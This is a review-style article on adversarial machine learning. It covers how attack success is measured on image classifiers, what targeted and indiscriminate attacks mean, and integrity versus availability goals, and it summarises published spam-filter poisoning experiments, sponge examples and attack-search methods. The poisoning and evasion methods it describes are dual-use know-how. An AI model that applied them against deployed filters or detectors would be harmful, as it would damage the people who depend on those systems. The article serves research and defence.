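# Targeted and indiscriminate attacks on machine learning: what attackers want and what papers measured

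## Background: attacks on classifiers and how their success is counted

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against them. Most of its experiments concern classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs such as photographs, emails or computer files into a fixed set of categories, called labels. An attacker tries to make the classifier choose a wrong label or to make it unusable. Researchers usually report how often an attack succeeded as a single percentage, but they have counted quite different outcomes as success, so the meaning of the percentage depends on the definition used.

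Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace research on attacks against machine learning to work on spam filters in 2004, which showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a spam message past a simple filter while keeping it readable. Interest grew sharply about ten years later, after Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to notice could make deep networks mislabel photographs. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example.

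### What a classifier does

A classifier with K labels computes a score for each label and answers with the label that scores highest. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write f(x)ᵢ for the score that image x receives for label i, so the classifier's answer is c(x) = argmaxᵢ f(x)ᵢ. An attacker therefore only needs to raise one wrong label's score above the correct label's, by any margin.

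The scores depend on numbers inside the network called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights until the loss, a measure of error, is small on a large collection of examples that people have labeled correctly.

In this invented example, which is simpler than a commercial product, a company uses face recognition to control a door. The classifier has 221 labels: one for each of 200 employees, one for each of 20 people barred from the building, and "unknown" for everybody else. A camera takes a picture and the classifier computes a score for each label. The lock opens if the highest-scoring label belongs to an employee, and an alarm sounds if it belongs to a barred person.

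Published research mostly uses standard collections of images, often MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, with 10 labels. CIFAR-10 also has 10 labels and consists of colour photographs of things like ships and cats, 32 by 32 pixels. Researchers usually test on its set of 10,000 images. ImageNet, in its usual form, has 1,000 labels, including separate ones for similar things such as German shepherds and Dobermans. The three collections differ a good deal in difficulty. With no attacker present, the ordinary networks that Athalye and colleagues used correctly labelled 99.3% of MNIST images, 95% of CIFAR-10 images and 78.0% of ImageNet images.

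### Evasion, poisoning and the size of the change

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides attacks by the stage at which they happen. In evasion, the attacker changes the input to a classifier that has already been trained. For example, an outsider might wear patterned glasses to fool the face classifier at a company's door. In poisoning, the attacker adds or modifies training examples so that the resulting model makes errors. Someone in the personnel office might slip a few photographs of the outsider into an employee's folder before the company trains its classifier. Most of the figures reported in the literature on images come from evasion attacks.

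An evasion experiment needs a limit on how much the attacker can change the input, called the perturbation budget. Without one, the attacker could replace his own photograph with an employee's, and nobody would learn anything about the classifier. The usual budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which some papers write as 0.031. A digital image stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so this budget lets the attacker move each number up or down by at most 8, about 3% of the range. All 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture may change at once. In symbols, the limit is ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where x is the original, x′ the altered version, ε the budget, and the left side the largest single change. Another common budget limits the overall length of the change, measured by the ℓ₂ norm, instead of limiting each pixel separately.

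*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still uses a budget of 8/255 unless it specifies otherwise. A success rate is nearly meaningless without its budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that an attacker who may shift each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. Some researchers instead fix the success rate and look for the smallest change that reaches it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) does this with a success rate of 90%.

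Per-pixel budgets are a poor model of attacks on a face-recognition door lock. A man in front of the camera can change his glasses or make-up, but he cannot adjust individual pixels. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such budgets match real threats poorly. They defend them because the definition is exact and because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too. But a good result at 8/255 does not show that the lock would withstand realistic changes.

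### How an attacker finds the change

The standard method, projected gradient descent, changes an image in small steps. At each step, the attacker's program computes which direction of change in each pixel value would raise the loss on the correct label, moves the value slightly in that direction, and trims any total change that exceeds the budget. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 with a total budget of 8, on a scale of 0 to 255, and took 20 steps in their hardest CIFAR-10 test. If the attacker needs one particular wrong label, the program lowers the loss on that label instead.

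This calculation requires the model's weights, so it is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a grey-box attack he has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights. In a black-box attack he knows little or nothing about the model's internals, though he can often submit inputs and see the outputs. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) separates attackers who see the scores from those who see only the winning label. The man at the door belongs in the second group at best, because he can observe only the lock and the alarm. He could also carry out a transfer attack by training his own classifier, computing an attack on it, and hoping that the attack also works on the company's.

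Many papers assume the attacker knows the full design. Carlini and colleagues justify this with an old principle of cryptography, that a defender should not count on keeping the design secret. A defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against one who knows less.

### Adversarial training

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which puts adversarial examples into the training itself. Mądry and colleagues express it as a problem with two nested parts:

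min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a training image, y for its correct label, δ for a change within the budget, L for the loss and E for the average over the training data. The inner part finds the change that most increases the current network's loss on each image. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the changed images. In practice, the program attacks each batch of images with a few steps of the method above and trains the network on the results.

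Adversarial training makes a classifier more resistant to attack but less accurate on unaltered images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues labels 95.2% of unaltered test images correctly after ordinary training. After adversarial training, it labels 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under their strongest attack. A loss of about eight points on unaltered images seems typical. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models with ordinary models of the same design, where published figures allowed it, and found an average gap of 7.9 points.

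### Two percentages with different denominators

Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Strictly, an input should count only if its label stays correct under every change within the budget, but nobody can check every change for networks of any useful size. *RobustBlack* (2024) explains that testing with an actual attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might have caused more errors. For example, the same network from Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 56.1% against a single-step attack, 50.0% against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

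Published defences have failed for this reason. Athalye and colleagues re-examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and broke six completely and a seventh partly. Researchers now usually compare defences using AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard that applies it. Bunzel counts 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at a perturbation limit of 8/255, with a mean robust accuracy of 53.4%. The most robust model has an accuracy of 75.3% under attack and 93.6% on unaltered images.

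Attack success rate looks like the same quantity seen from the other side. It usually isn't, because most researchers leave out the inputs that the classifier got wrong before anyone attacked:

robust accuracy = inputs still correct under attack ÷ all test inputs

attack success rate = inputs turned from correct to wrong ÷ inputs correct beforehand

The earlier network, with 87.3% ordinary accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy, labels 8,730 of 10,000 test images correctly without an attack and 4,580 under attack. Assuming the attack never corrects a mistake by accident, it spoils 4,150 of the 8,730 images, a success rate of 47.5%. The network mislabels the other 1,270 images even without an attack, and counting those as successes too gives 54.2%. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues state that robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate.

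Choosing between robust accuracy and attack success rate can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose model A labels 95% of unaltered images correctly and 50% under attack, while model B labels 80% and 48% correctly. Model A has the higher robust accuracy, but the attack succeeds on 47% of the images A had labeled correctly, compared with 40% for B. Robust accuracy is the better measure for a buyer who cares how often the system works. Someone studying the errors that the attack adds has reason to prefer the success rate, which is why *RobustBlack* reports it. The difference between the two measures is small on MNIST but large on ImageNet, where an ordinary network may already mislabel 22 in 100 unaltered images.

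Papers use different denominators for an attack's success rate. *SAIPAS* (2025), on object recognition in radar images, divides by the number of inputs that the classifier got right before the attack and calls the result a fooling rate. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) divides by all samples. Carlini and colleagues note another variant, in which an attack succeeds whenever it changes the label, so an attack could count as a success even if it corrected the classifier's mistake.

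Dong and colleagues calculate success rates with two different denominators in the same benchmark. For untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong label, they divide by the number of inputs the model classified correctly before the attack. For targeted attacks, which succeed only if the model gives one wrong label chosen in advance, they divide by the total number of inputs. One of the ImageNet defences they tested labels 49.0% of unaltered images correctly, so with their sample of 1,000 images, its untargeted rate is calculated from roughly 490 images and its targeted rate from all 1,000. Subtracting one rate from the other therefore would not isolate the effect of the attacker's goal.

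In targeted attacks, too, the attack success rate and the classifier's accuracy need not add up to 100%. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reports that, against one ImageNet defence at a budget of 16/255, the attacker obtained the chosen label in 98.6% of cases and the classifier kept the correct one in 0.6%. In the remaining 0.8%, the classifier gave some other wrong label. Such cases could be much more common against a stronger defence, and each counts as a failure for the attacker even though the classifier is wrong. A targeted attack can therefore have a low success rate even when the classifier is nearly always wrong.

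### One door, four aims

The man outside the door is on the barred list, but the staff don't know him. He may want to pass as the finance director, because her label also opens the room with the safe. In that case, only one of the 220 labels other than his own will work. If he only wants to get in, the label of any of the 200 employees will do. If he only wants to walk past the camera without setting off the alarm, he can use any label except his own or another barred person's. Most experiments copy the simplest version of this aim, in which any of the 220 other labels counts as a success. Or he may want to stop the door from working so that the staff can't get in. Counting the wrong labels given to his own picture would not measure whether he had done that.

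Suppose a tester takes 100 photographs of a stranger, all of which the classifier labels correctly, and alters each within the budget to lower the score of the correct label. The classifier now mislabels 90 of them, 60 as an employee, including 3 as the finance director. The tester could accurately report an attack success rate of 90%, 60% or 3%, depending on which outcome counts as success. Robust accuracy would be 10% in every case. If the classifier controls a lock that opens for any employee, 60 of the altered photographs would open it. A company that saw only the 3% figure might keep the lock, and a company that saw only the 90% figure still couldn't work out how often an intruder gets in. Readers therefore need to know which outcome a published success rate counts: any wrong label, any employee's label, or one particular employee's label.

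## Which inputs, which errors, which security property: three parts of an attacker's goal

The four aims of the man at the company's door don't cover whether he must get in himself or can send any accomplice the camera misreads. Biggio and Roli divide an attacker's goal into three parts, which they call error specificity, attack specificity and security violation.

Attack specificity is whether the attacker cares about particular inputs or users, or is indiscriminate and will accept any of them. Error specificity is whether the attacker needs one particular wrong label (a specific error) or will accept any wrong label (a generic error). The security violation is the kind of damage the attacker wants to do. In an integrity violation, the system gives outputs that serve the attacker but otherwise appears to work. In an availability violation, it becomes unusable, unreliable or too slow for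 legitimate users. Biggio and Roli also list privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information about the model or its users, but these don't require a wrong output.

Error specificity and attack specificity give four combinations, and all of them could occur at the door.

| | Only one wrong label will do | Any wrong label will do |
|---|---|---|
| Particular input | The barred man himself must pass as the finance director. | The barred man himself must get any label except his own. |
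| Any input | One member of a gang, no matter which, must pass as the finance director. | A rival of the manufacturer wants to show the classifier misnaming somebody, no matter whom. |

All four examples are integrity violations, because the lock still works for everyone else. Availability violations can fall into the same cells. Suppose an attacker has tampered with the training photographs. If the classifier misclassifies only the finance director, always as "unknown", the attacker has chosen both the person and the wrong label. If it mislabels so many staff and strangers that the company removes the system, the attacker hasn't chosen a particular person or wrong label.

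### How "targeted" acquired two meanings

In early work on the security of machine learning, "targeted" described the input. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified attacks on an intrusion detection system, a program that watches network traffic and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion. They called an attack targeted if it focused on one event or a small set of events, as when an attacker has one particular exploit to deliver. An indiscriminate attacker had a looser goal, such as getting any intrusion past the detector, and so could choose among hundreds of exploits. They described the distinction as a continuous spectrum.

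The same group developed the scheme in *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010). They classified attacks by whether the attacker can influence training, whether he violates integrity or availability, and whether he is targeted or indiscriminate. They regarded these choices as independent, so they counted at least eight classes of attack. One of their examples is a spammer who wants to get an advertisement past a filter that learns from incoming mail. He first sends harmless messages containing the advertisement's words in a different order, so that the filter learns to associate those words with legitimate mail. The attack is targeted if he has one particular advertisement to send, and indiscriminate if he has many variants and needs only one of them to get through.

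But "indiscriminate" covers two rather different goals. The spammer with many variants needs only one success, while the saboteur in another of the 2010 examples needs a great many, because he wants the filter to block a large part of all legitimate mail. The same success rate per message can therefore be enough for one attacker and too low for the other. If each of 100 spam variants independently has a 3% chance of passing the filter, at least one gets through about 95% of the time, whereas a saboteur who gets only 3% of legitimate messages blocked has nearly failed.

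Research on deep networks brought in the other meaning. Papernot and colleagues, in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), list four goals:

- Confidence reduction makes the classifier less sure of its answer.
- Misclassification changes the answer to any other label.
- Targeted misclassification produces an input that receives one chosen label.
- Source/target misclassification makes one specific input receive one chosen label.

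"Targeted" now described the output. An image of meaningless static that the classifier labels as the finance director would count as targeted misclassification. Papernot and colleagues classed all four goals, including the one that any wrong label would satisfy, as attacks on the integrity of the classifier's output.

A later survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018), arranges the four goals in order of increasing complexity. Targeted misclassification adds the requirement of a specific output, and source/target misclassification adds the requirement of a specific input as well. The ordering has no separate place for an attacker who requires only a specific input, like the barred man who will take any label but his own. The order also need not hold in practice. An attacker who may start from a blank picture might obtain the director's label more easily than an attacker limited to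 small perturbations of a given photograph could obtain any wrong label.

Researchers have mostly worked on the goals that change the label. *Adversarial Examples* (2018), another survey, found that confidence reduction was unexplored in the literature on adversarial examples and that most publications on attacks neglected the threat model, meaning what the attacker wants and can do. Confidence reduction leaves the classifier's answer correct, but it can still do damage where an operator acts only on answers above some level of confidence.

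In 2019, Carlini and colleagues presented "source-target" and "targeted" as two names for one attack, in which the attacker moves examples from one class into another class of the attacker's choice. Biggio and Roli explain in a footnote why they use separate terms for the choice of inputs and the type of error. A paper on test-time attacks had used "targeted" and "indiscriminate" for specific and generic errors, but they did not follow it because many earlier papers had used those words for the choice of inputs.

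The older sense is still used. The NIST report *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025) defines targeted poisoning as an attack on the integrity of a few chosen samples. Readers who see "targeted attack" in a paper therefore need to check both whether a different wrong label would also have counted as a success and whether an error on a different input would have.

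### When there are only two labels

Barreno and colleagues didn't need a term for error specificity because their detectors had only two labels, harmful and benign, which left one possible wrong label for each input. A spammer who wants any error on his spam message has the same goal as one who wants the filter to call it legitimate. Their 2010 paper limits the analysis to two labels and leaves more labels to future work, on the grounds that extending the treatment of errors isn't straightforward.

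The mathematics gives the same result. As in the earlier notation, f(x′)ᵢ is the score that the altered input x′ receives for label i. For an input whose true label is k, Biggio and Roli have an attacker who accepts any error maximise

max over l ≠ k of f(x′)ₗ − f(x′)ₖ

which is the lead of the best wrong label over the correct one. An attacker who needs label t maximises

f(x′)ₜ − max over l ≠ t of f(x′)ₗ

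which is the lead of the chosen label over its best competitor. With many labels, these lead to different places: the attacker who accepts any error heads for whichever wrong label is nearest, while the other must reach t however far away it is. If k and t are the only labels, both expressions reduce to f(x′)ₜ − f(x′)ₖ.

The direction of the error remains open. A malware detector can call a malicious program benign, or a benign program malicious. With K labels there are K(K − 1) pairs of true and wrong label, so a two-label detector can make 2 kinds of error and the 221-label door classifier can make 48,620. Carlini and colleagues observe that people defending a malware detector may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign.

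A single accuracy figure can hide which kind of error a detector makes. Suppose a tester alters 500 malicious and 500 benign programs and runs two detectors on them. Detector A misses 400 malicious programs and raises 50 false alarms, while detector B misses 50 and raises 400 false alarms. Both have a robust accuracy of 55%, but a virus author would much rather face A, where he succeeds 80% of the time, than B, where he succeeds 10% of the time. An office might consider B worse because it keeps deleting the office's software, but counting false alarms on altered programs in robust accuracy assumes that somebody is trying to cause them.

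Attackers sometimes want a security system to classify harmless input as malicious. Barreno and colleagues give the example of an unscrupulous merchant who wants the system to mistake visits to a competitor's web shop for intrusions and block them. But someone who writes a harmless program normally has no reason to disguise it as malware.

With only two labels, an attacker who sufficiently reduces a detector's confidence that an input is malicious also causes an error, because the detector typically computes a score for how malicious the input looks and compares it with a threshold. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, point out that an attack which stops just past the threshold is easy to defeat, because the defender can make the threshold slightly stricter, though this causes more false alarms. They therefore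 assume that the attacker pushes the score as far towards "legitimate" as the attack budget allows.

### From too many errors to no timely access

In their 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues defined an integrity attack as one that gets intrusions classified as normal. They defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, including both missed intrusions and false alarms, that the system is effectively unusable. They did not specify how many errors that takes. Their table of attacks includes a narrower availability attack, in which the errors make the system unusable for one person or service.

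Four years later the emphasis had shifted from the number of errors to their direction. In the 2010 version, integrity attacks work through missed intrusions, while availability attacks cause denial of service, usually through false alarms. The new version also has a formula for the damage:

total cost = Σ C(x, f(x), y)

The sum runs over all inputs x that the classifier receives, y is the true label, f(x) is the classifier's answer, and C is the cost of giving that answer to that input. The paper generally assumes that the attacker gains about as much as the defender loses. In a targeted attack, in the older sense, only a few inputs have a high cost. In an integrity attack the high costs fall on missed intrusions, and in an availability attack they fall on false alarms. With more labels, the formula could also represent error specificity, since C can depend on which wrong label the classifier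 gives. But the sum has no threshold beyond which users give up on the system, and it has no term for time, so a correct answer has the same cost whether it arrives at once or an hour late.

Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other people's or programs' "timely and reliable access" to the system's services. Errors can cause this disruption, but the definition doesn't require them. They define an integrity violation as one that forces the system to perform badly at its intended purpose and to produce predictions that match the attacker's objective. This is also broader than the early definition, since it applies to a photo classifier with a thousand labels as well as to an intrusion detector.

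The NIST wording settles the case of the late answer but not some others. Deciding how many wrong answers make access unreliable still takes judgement, as it did in 2006. An experiment on a spam filter helps show what that judgement involves.

### Two ways to poison a spam filter

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tried an indiscriminate attack and a targeted attack, in the older sense, on the same program. SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads at the time, learns from emails that already carry the label spam or legitimate. It gives each word w a raw score for how strongly the word suggests spam:

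P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate emails in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. SpamBayes smooths these scores and combines those of the most informative words into one message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message legitimate if its score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

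The researchers assumed that the victim periodically retrains the filter on the mail he receives, and that the attacker can write the text of his emails but not their headers. They also assumed that the attacker's emails always enter the training set as spam. The attack depends on this apparent restriction, because it makes the filter associate each word the attacker includes with spam.

Suppose a training set has 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails, and the word "invoice" appears in 10 of the spam emails and 200 of the legitimate ones, which gives it a raw score of 0.05. If an attacker adds 100 spam emails that each contain every word in the dictionary, the score rises to 0.35. A rarer word, which was in 1 spam and 20 legitimate emails, also starts at 0.05 but rises to 0.83. An ordinary business letter contains many rarer words, so its overall score can rise a good deal.

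Nelson and colleagues tested this dictionary attack on training sets of 10,000 emails, half of them spam, from a public collection built around the archive of the company Enron. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet discussion groups, which include slang and common misspellings, and did more damage. With 101 attack emails, about 1% of the training set, the Usenet version made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. The researchers judged that most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter. The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because the attack emails are very long. At 2% of the training set, the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set.

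In the focused attack, the attacker wants the filter to block one expected message. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who doesn't want a customer to receive a competitor's bid. He sends spam containing words he expects the bid to include, such as the names of the competitor's products and staff. The researchers tested this with a 5,000-message inbox and 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails as targets. The simulated attacker guessed each word of the target with a fixed probability and sent 300 attack emails, which is 6% of the inbox, though the paper gives 16%. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the label changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack emails and half the words guessed, SpamBayes misclassified the target 32% of the time. With only 20 targets, these rates are rough, but they show that the attacker doesn't need to know the message exactly.

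A defence called Reject On Negative Impact worked against the dictionary attack but not the focused attack. Before admitting an email to the training set, the defence trains small filters with and without it and checks whether it makes them worse on 50 other messages. In a preliminary test, the defence caught every dictionary attack email and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam emails. It couldn't distinguish focused attack emails from ordinary spam, a weakness that testing only the dictionary attack would have missed. A focused attack email poisons the filter against one future message, so it does little harm to the 50 messages used for the check.

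The direction of errors also matters in judging a second defence, which resets the filter's two thresholds after each retraining, on the theory that the attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together. Under the dictionary attack, the filter then never labelled legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure", even when attack emails made up only 1% of the inbox. Confidence reduction therefore does practical damage. The researchers regard too much "unsure" mail as nearly as troublesome as outright errors, since somebody still has to read through it.

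Nelson and colleagues classify both experiments as availability attacks because both make the filter block legitimate mail. The dictionary attack fits every definition of an availability attack. Its further purpose is to get the victim to switch off the filter and see the spammer's advertisements. The focused attack is harder to classify, because the filter still works for all other mail, the victim notices nothing, and the only error is the one the attacker wanted. Under the NIST definitions it looks more like targeted poisoning, which Vassilev and colleagues put under integrity. The availability label still has some justification, since the missing bid means that the customer has lost reliable access to his mail. In such a case, it is more informative to state that the attack causes one direction of error on one chosen message, with no visible breakdown, than to give it either label.

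### Slow answers, and a gap in the research

Poisoning requires some control over training. An attacker who can only submit inputs to a finished model may also want to make it unavailable, but for years researchers paid little attention to this possibility. In a 2010 survey, Barreno and colleagues found that such attacks on the learning part of a system were uncommon. They suspected that an attacker who couldn't influence training would find easier ways to deny service. The only entry for this kind of attack in their table of related work is a study of ordinary denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a computer with traffic.

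They did sketch how an attack on the learner might work. Some spam filters analysed pictures attached to emails, which took much longer than analysing text. An attacker could send so many pictures that processing them delayed or blocked other mail, even if the filter labelled every picture correctly.

Biggio and colleagues dismissed test-time availability attacks more bluntly in their 2014 review of support vector machines, a type of classifier then popular in security. After giving examples of the other kinds of attack on a detector for malicious PDF files, they wrote that these attacks were possible in some applications but "not currently considered to be of interest". They gave no evidence that the attacks were difficult or harmless, and their experiments covered evasion, poisoning and privacy. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli sort the main known attacks into a table by the attacker's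 goal and the data the attacker controls. The cell for availability attacks through test inputs contains only a dash.

The gap is understandable, because security researchers of the time started from attackers like spammers, who earn money when their messages arrive. But a taxonomy of known attacks also influences what people choose to measure. If the test-time column lists only evasion, they will naturally measure evasion and count wrong labels.

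In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs designed to make a neural network use as much time or energy as possible. The attack works because many models do more work for some inputs than for others. A translation program that produces its output piece by piece, for instance, runs longer when the input leads it to produce a long output. The attacker searches for inputs that make the model do more work and doesn't care whether the output is correct. An experimenter has to measure the result in seconds or units of energy, because a sponge example can leave robust accuracy unchanged.

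By March 2025, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues listed such attacks as "energy-latency attacks," a type of availability attack, and noted that researchers had developed them for many tasks in computer vision and language processing. They are practical against a public service because the attacker only needs to be able to submit queries. The NIST report mentions them in only one sentence of its discussion of attackers' goals, and its index lists them only for predictive systems such as classifiers. For generative systems, the index's availability entries are data poisoning and malicious instructions in a model's input.

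### Why "untargeted" does not mean "availability"

In poisoning research, an untargeted attack is often an attack on availability, but this isn't necessarily so in evasion. Biggio and Roli describe availability poisoning as an attempt to maximise the model's errors on its test data, and an attacker with that aim usually accepts any input and any wrong label. People sometimes treat untargeted attacks in general as attacks on availability, apparently because they assume that an attacker who doesn't care which error occurs must want to break the system.

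An attack that makes a model give one photograph any wrong label is untargeted, but it doesn't affect other users. Even if the barred man's untargeted success rate is 90%, all 200 employees can still open the door. Papernot and colleagues and NIST would both call this an attack on integrity. It also fits the 2006 definition, provided that the error lets in someone who should have been stopped. A photo program labeling a cat as a dog is hard to classify under that definition because there is no intruder.

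A flood of false alarms violates availability under every definition, at least after the staff start ignoring the detector or turn it off. To cause one, the attacker needs errors in one direction, because missed intrusions wouldn't raise any alarms. If the detector has two labels, he needs it to label a large number of harmless inputs as intrusions. An availability attack can therefore require as specific an error as an impersonation does.

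If an attacker makes the classifier lock out one employee, the finance director, the attack is targeted in the older sense because it affects a chosen person. Any of 21 labels would keep her outside: "unknown" or the name of one of the 20 barred people. The attacker doesn't need a specific label from this set, but not every wrong label works, because another employee's name would open the door for her. Barreno and colleagues covered this case in 2006 when they described a system that becomes unusable for one person. Such an attack would barely lower overall accuracy. If all 200 employees use the door equally often, a classifier that always fails for one of them and never for the others is still right 99.5% of the time.

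An attacker can also delay correct answers without causing any wrong labels. Suppose someone keeps submitting inputs that occupy the classifier's processor, so it takes ten minutes to recognise each employee. This would not count as an attack under the 2006 definition, which counts errors. Under NIST's definition, the attack has succeeded because the staff have lost timely access. A tester who reports only robust accuracy or an untargeted success rate would give this door a perfect score despite the delays.

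## How much a result for one goal says about the other

A result for untargeted attacks limits what the result for targeted attacks can be, and vice versa, because both search the same set of altered images. A count of wrong labels, however, gives no information about delays.

### Reachable labels

Take an image x that a classifier labels correctly as y. As before, c(x) is the classifier's answer for x. The attacker may submit any altered image x′ within the budget, so that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The two goals are then two conditions on x′:

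- An untargeted attack succeeds if c(x′) ≠ y.
- An attack targeted at label t succeeds if c(x′) = t.

A wrong label is reachable if the classifier assigns it to at least one permitted x′. An attacker with perfect search always finds a suitable x′ if one exists, so his targeted attack succeeds if the target label t is reachable, and his untargeted attack succeeds if at least one wrong label is reachable. With perfect search, an untargeted attack therefore succeeds on an image x exactly when at least one of the K − 1 possible targeted attacks would.

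A guarantee against untargeted attacks also covers targeted attacks. Kawamoto (2019), in *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning*, derives this in formal logic, using the standard example of a panda that a classifier mistakes for a gibbon. If the classifier still recognises at least 99% of pandas after any permitted change, it can't classify more than 1% of them as gibbons. The converse doesn't hold, because a guarantee that at most 1% of altered pandas are classified as gibbons would still be true if the other 99% were classified as lemurs.

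### Upper and lower bounds

Let r be the number of reachable labels for an image. If a tester picks the target at random from the K − 1 wrong labels, the attack succeeds with probability r/(K − 1). The untargeted attack succeeds with certainty if r is at least 1, and fails if r is 0. If r is 0, both rates are 0. Otherwise r is between 1 and K − 1, which gives

r/(K − 1) ≤ 1 ≤ r

Averaging over all the images gives

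T ≤ U ≤ (K − 1) × T

where U is the untargeted success rate and T is the average targeted success rate. Both rates must use the same budget and the same correctly classified images. U equals T if the attacker can push each image either to every wrong label or to none. U reaches its upper limit if every image he can push at all has exactly one reachable label.

With two labels, the bounds make T and U equal because only one error is possible. With more labels, they quickly become loose. When the untargeted success rate is 100%, the average targeted success rate can be as low as 11.1% for 10 labels and 0.1% for 1,000 labels. A targeted success rate of 5% on CIFAR-10 means that the untargeted rate is between 5% and 45%. On ImageNet, the untargeted rate could still be 100% when the targeted rate is only 0.2%.

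The lower limit on T applies to the average over all targets, so the success rate for a particular target can be below it. If an attacker can make the face classifier at the company's door mislabel 90% of a stranger's photographs, his success rate at getting them labelled as the finance director could be anything from 0% to 90%.

A tester also cannot measure a targeted success rate by running untargeted attacks and counting the labels that result. In the earlier example, 3 of the 100 altered photographs received the director's label, though the tester wasn't aiming for it. An attacker who aimed for that label and searched perfectly might obtain it for many more.

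### Two small examples

Suppose a classifier has four labels, so each image has three wrong ones. A tester with perfect search attacks six images and finds that the numbers of reachable wrong labels for each image are 3, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.

- The untargeted success rate is 67%, because four of the six images have at least one reachable label.
- The success rate for random targets is 33% on average, because 6 of the 18 combinations of image and wrong label are reachable.
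- The success rate for the hardest target is 17%, because only the first image can take on all three wrong labels.

Nothing about the classifier, the images or the budget differs between these figures.

The choice of goal can also reverse a ranking of models. Suppose each image has three possible wrong labels. In model A, an attacker can push every image to exactly one of them. In model B, he can push half of the images to all three and the other half to none.

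| | Untargeted | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Model B is more robust if any error counts, and model A is more robust if the attacker needs a randomly chosen label. A buyer who worries about one particular error can't choose A on this basis, because the one label an attacker can reach on A might always be the one the buyer fears.

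### Target rules and the size of the change

A targeted experiment needs a target rule, which determines the wrong label to aim for. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, use three, named from the attacker's point of view. In the best case, they attack every wrong label and report the easiest. In the average case, they pick a wrong label at random. In the worst case, they attack every wrong label and report the hardest. The best case has the same goal as an untargeted attack, which they describe in a footnote as a faster but often less accurate way of attacking each label and keeping the closest result.

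Instead of fixing a budget, Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest change that produces the target label. Their program minimises a sum of two terms:

size of the change + c × (lead of the best other label over the target)

The second term is zero once the target label leads. The weight c determines how much the program cares about reaching the target compared with keeping the change small, and a binary search looks for the smallest c that still produces the target. With no limit on the change, their attacks succeeded on every image under all three rules, so the rules differ only in how large a change they require. These are the mean changes for ordinary, undefended networks, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1:

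| Images and measure of change | Easiest label | Random label | Hardest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, overall length (ℓ₂) | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, overall length (ℓ₂) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, overall length (ℓ₂) | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST, largest single change (ℓ∞) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, largest single change (ℓ∞) | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, largest single change (ℓ∞) | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
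| ImageNet, number of pixels changed | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

The hardest target label needs a change about 1.9 times as large as the easiest on MNIST, 3 times on CIFAR-10 and 7 times on ImageNet, measured by overall length. When the attacker minimizes the number of pixels changed, the ratio on ImageNet is over 100. A larger gap is plausible on ImageNet because, with 1,000 labels, an image probably has both a very similar label nearby and a very dissimilar one far away.

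The true gap on ImageNet is probably even larger. To save time, Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 randomly chosen targets per image, so they had about a 10% chance of including the easiest label and the same chance of including the hardest.

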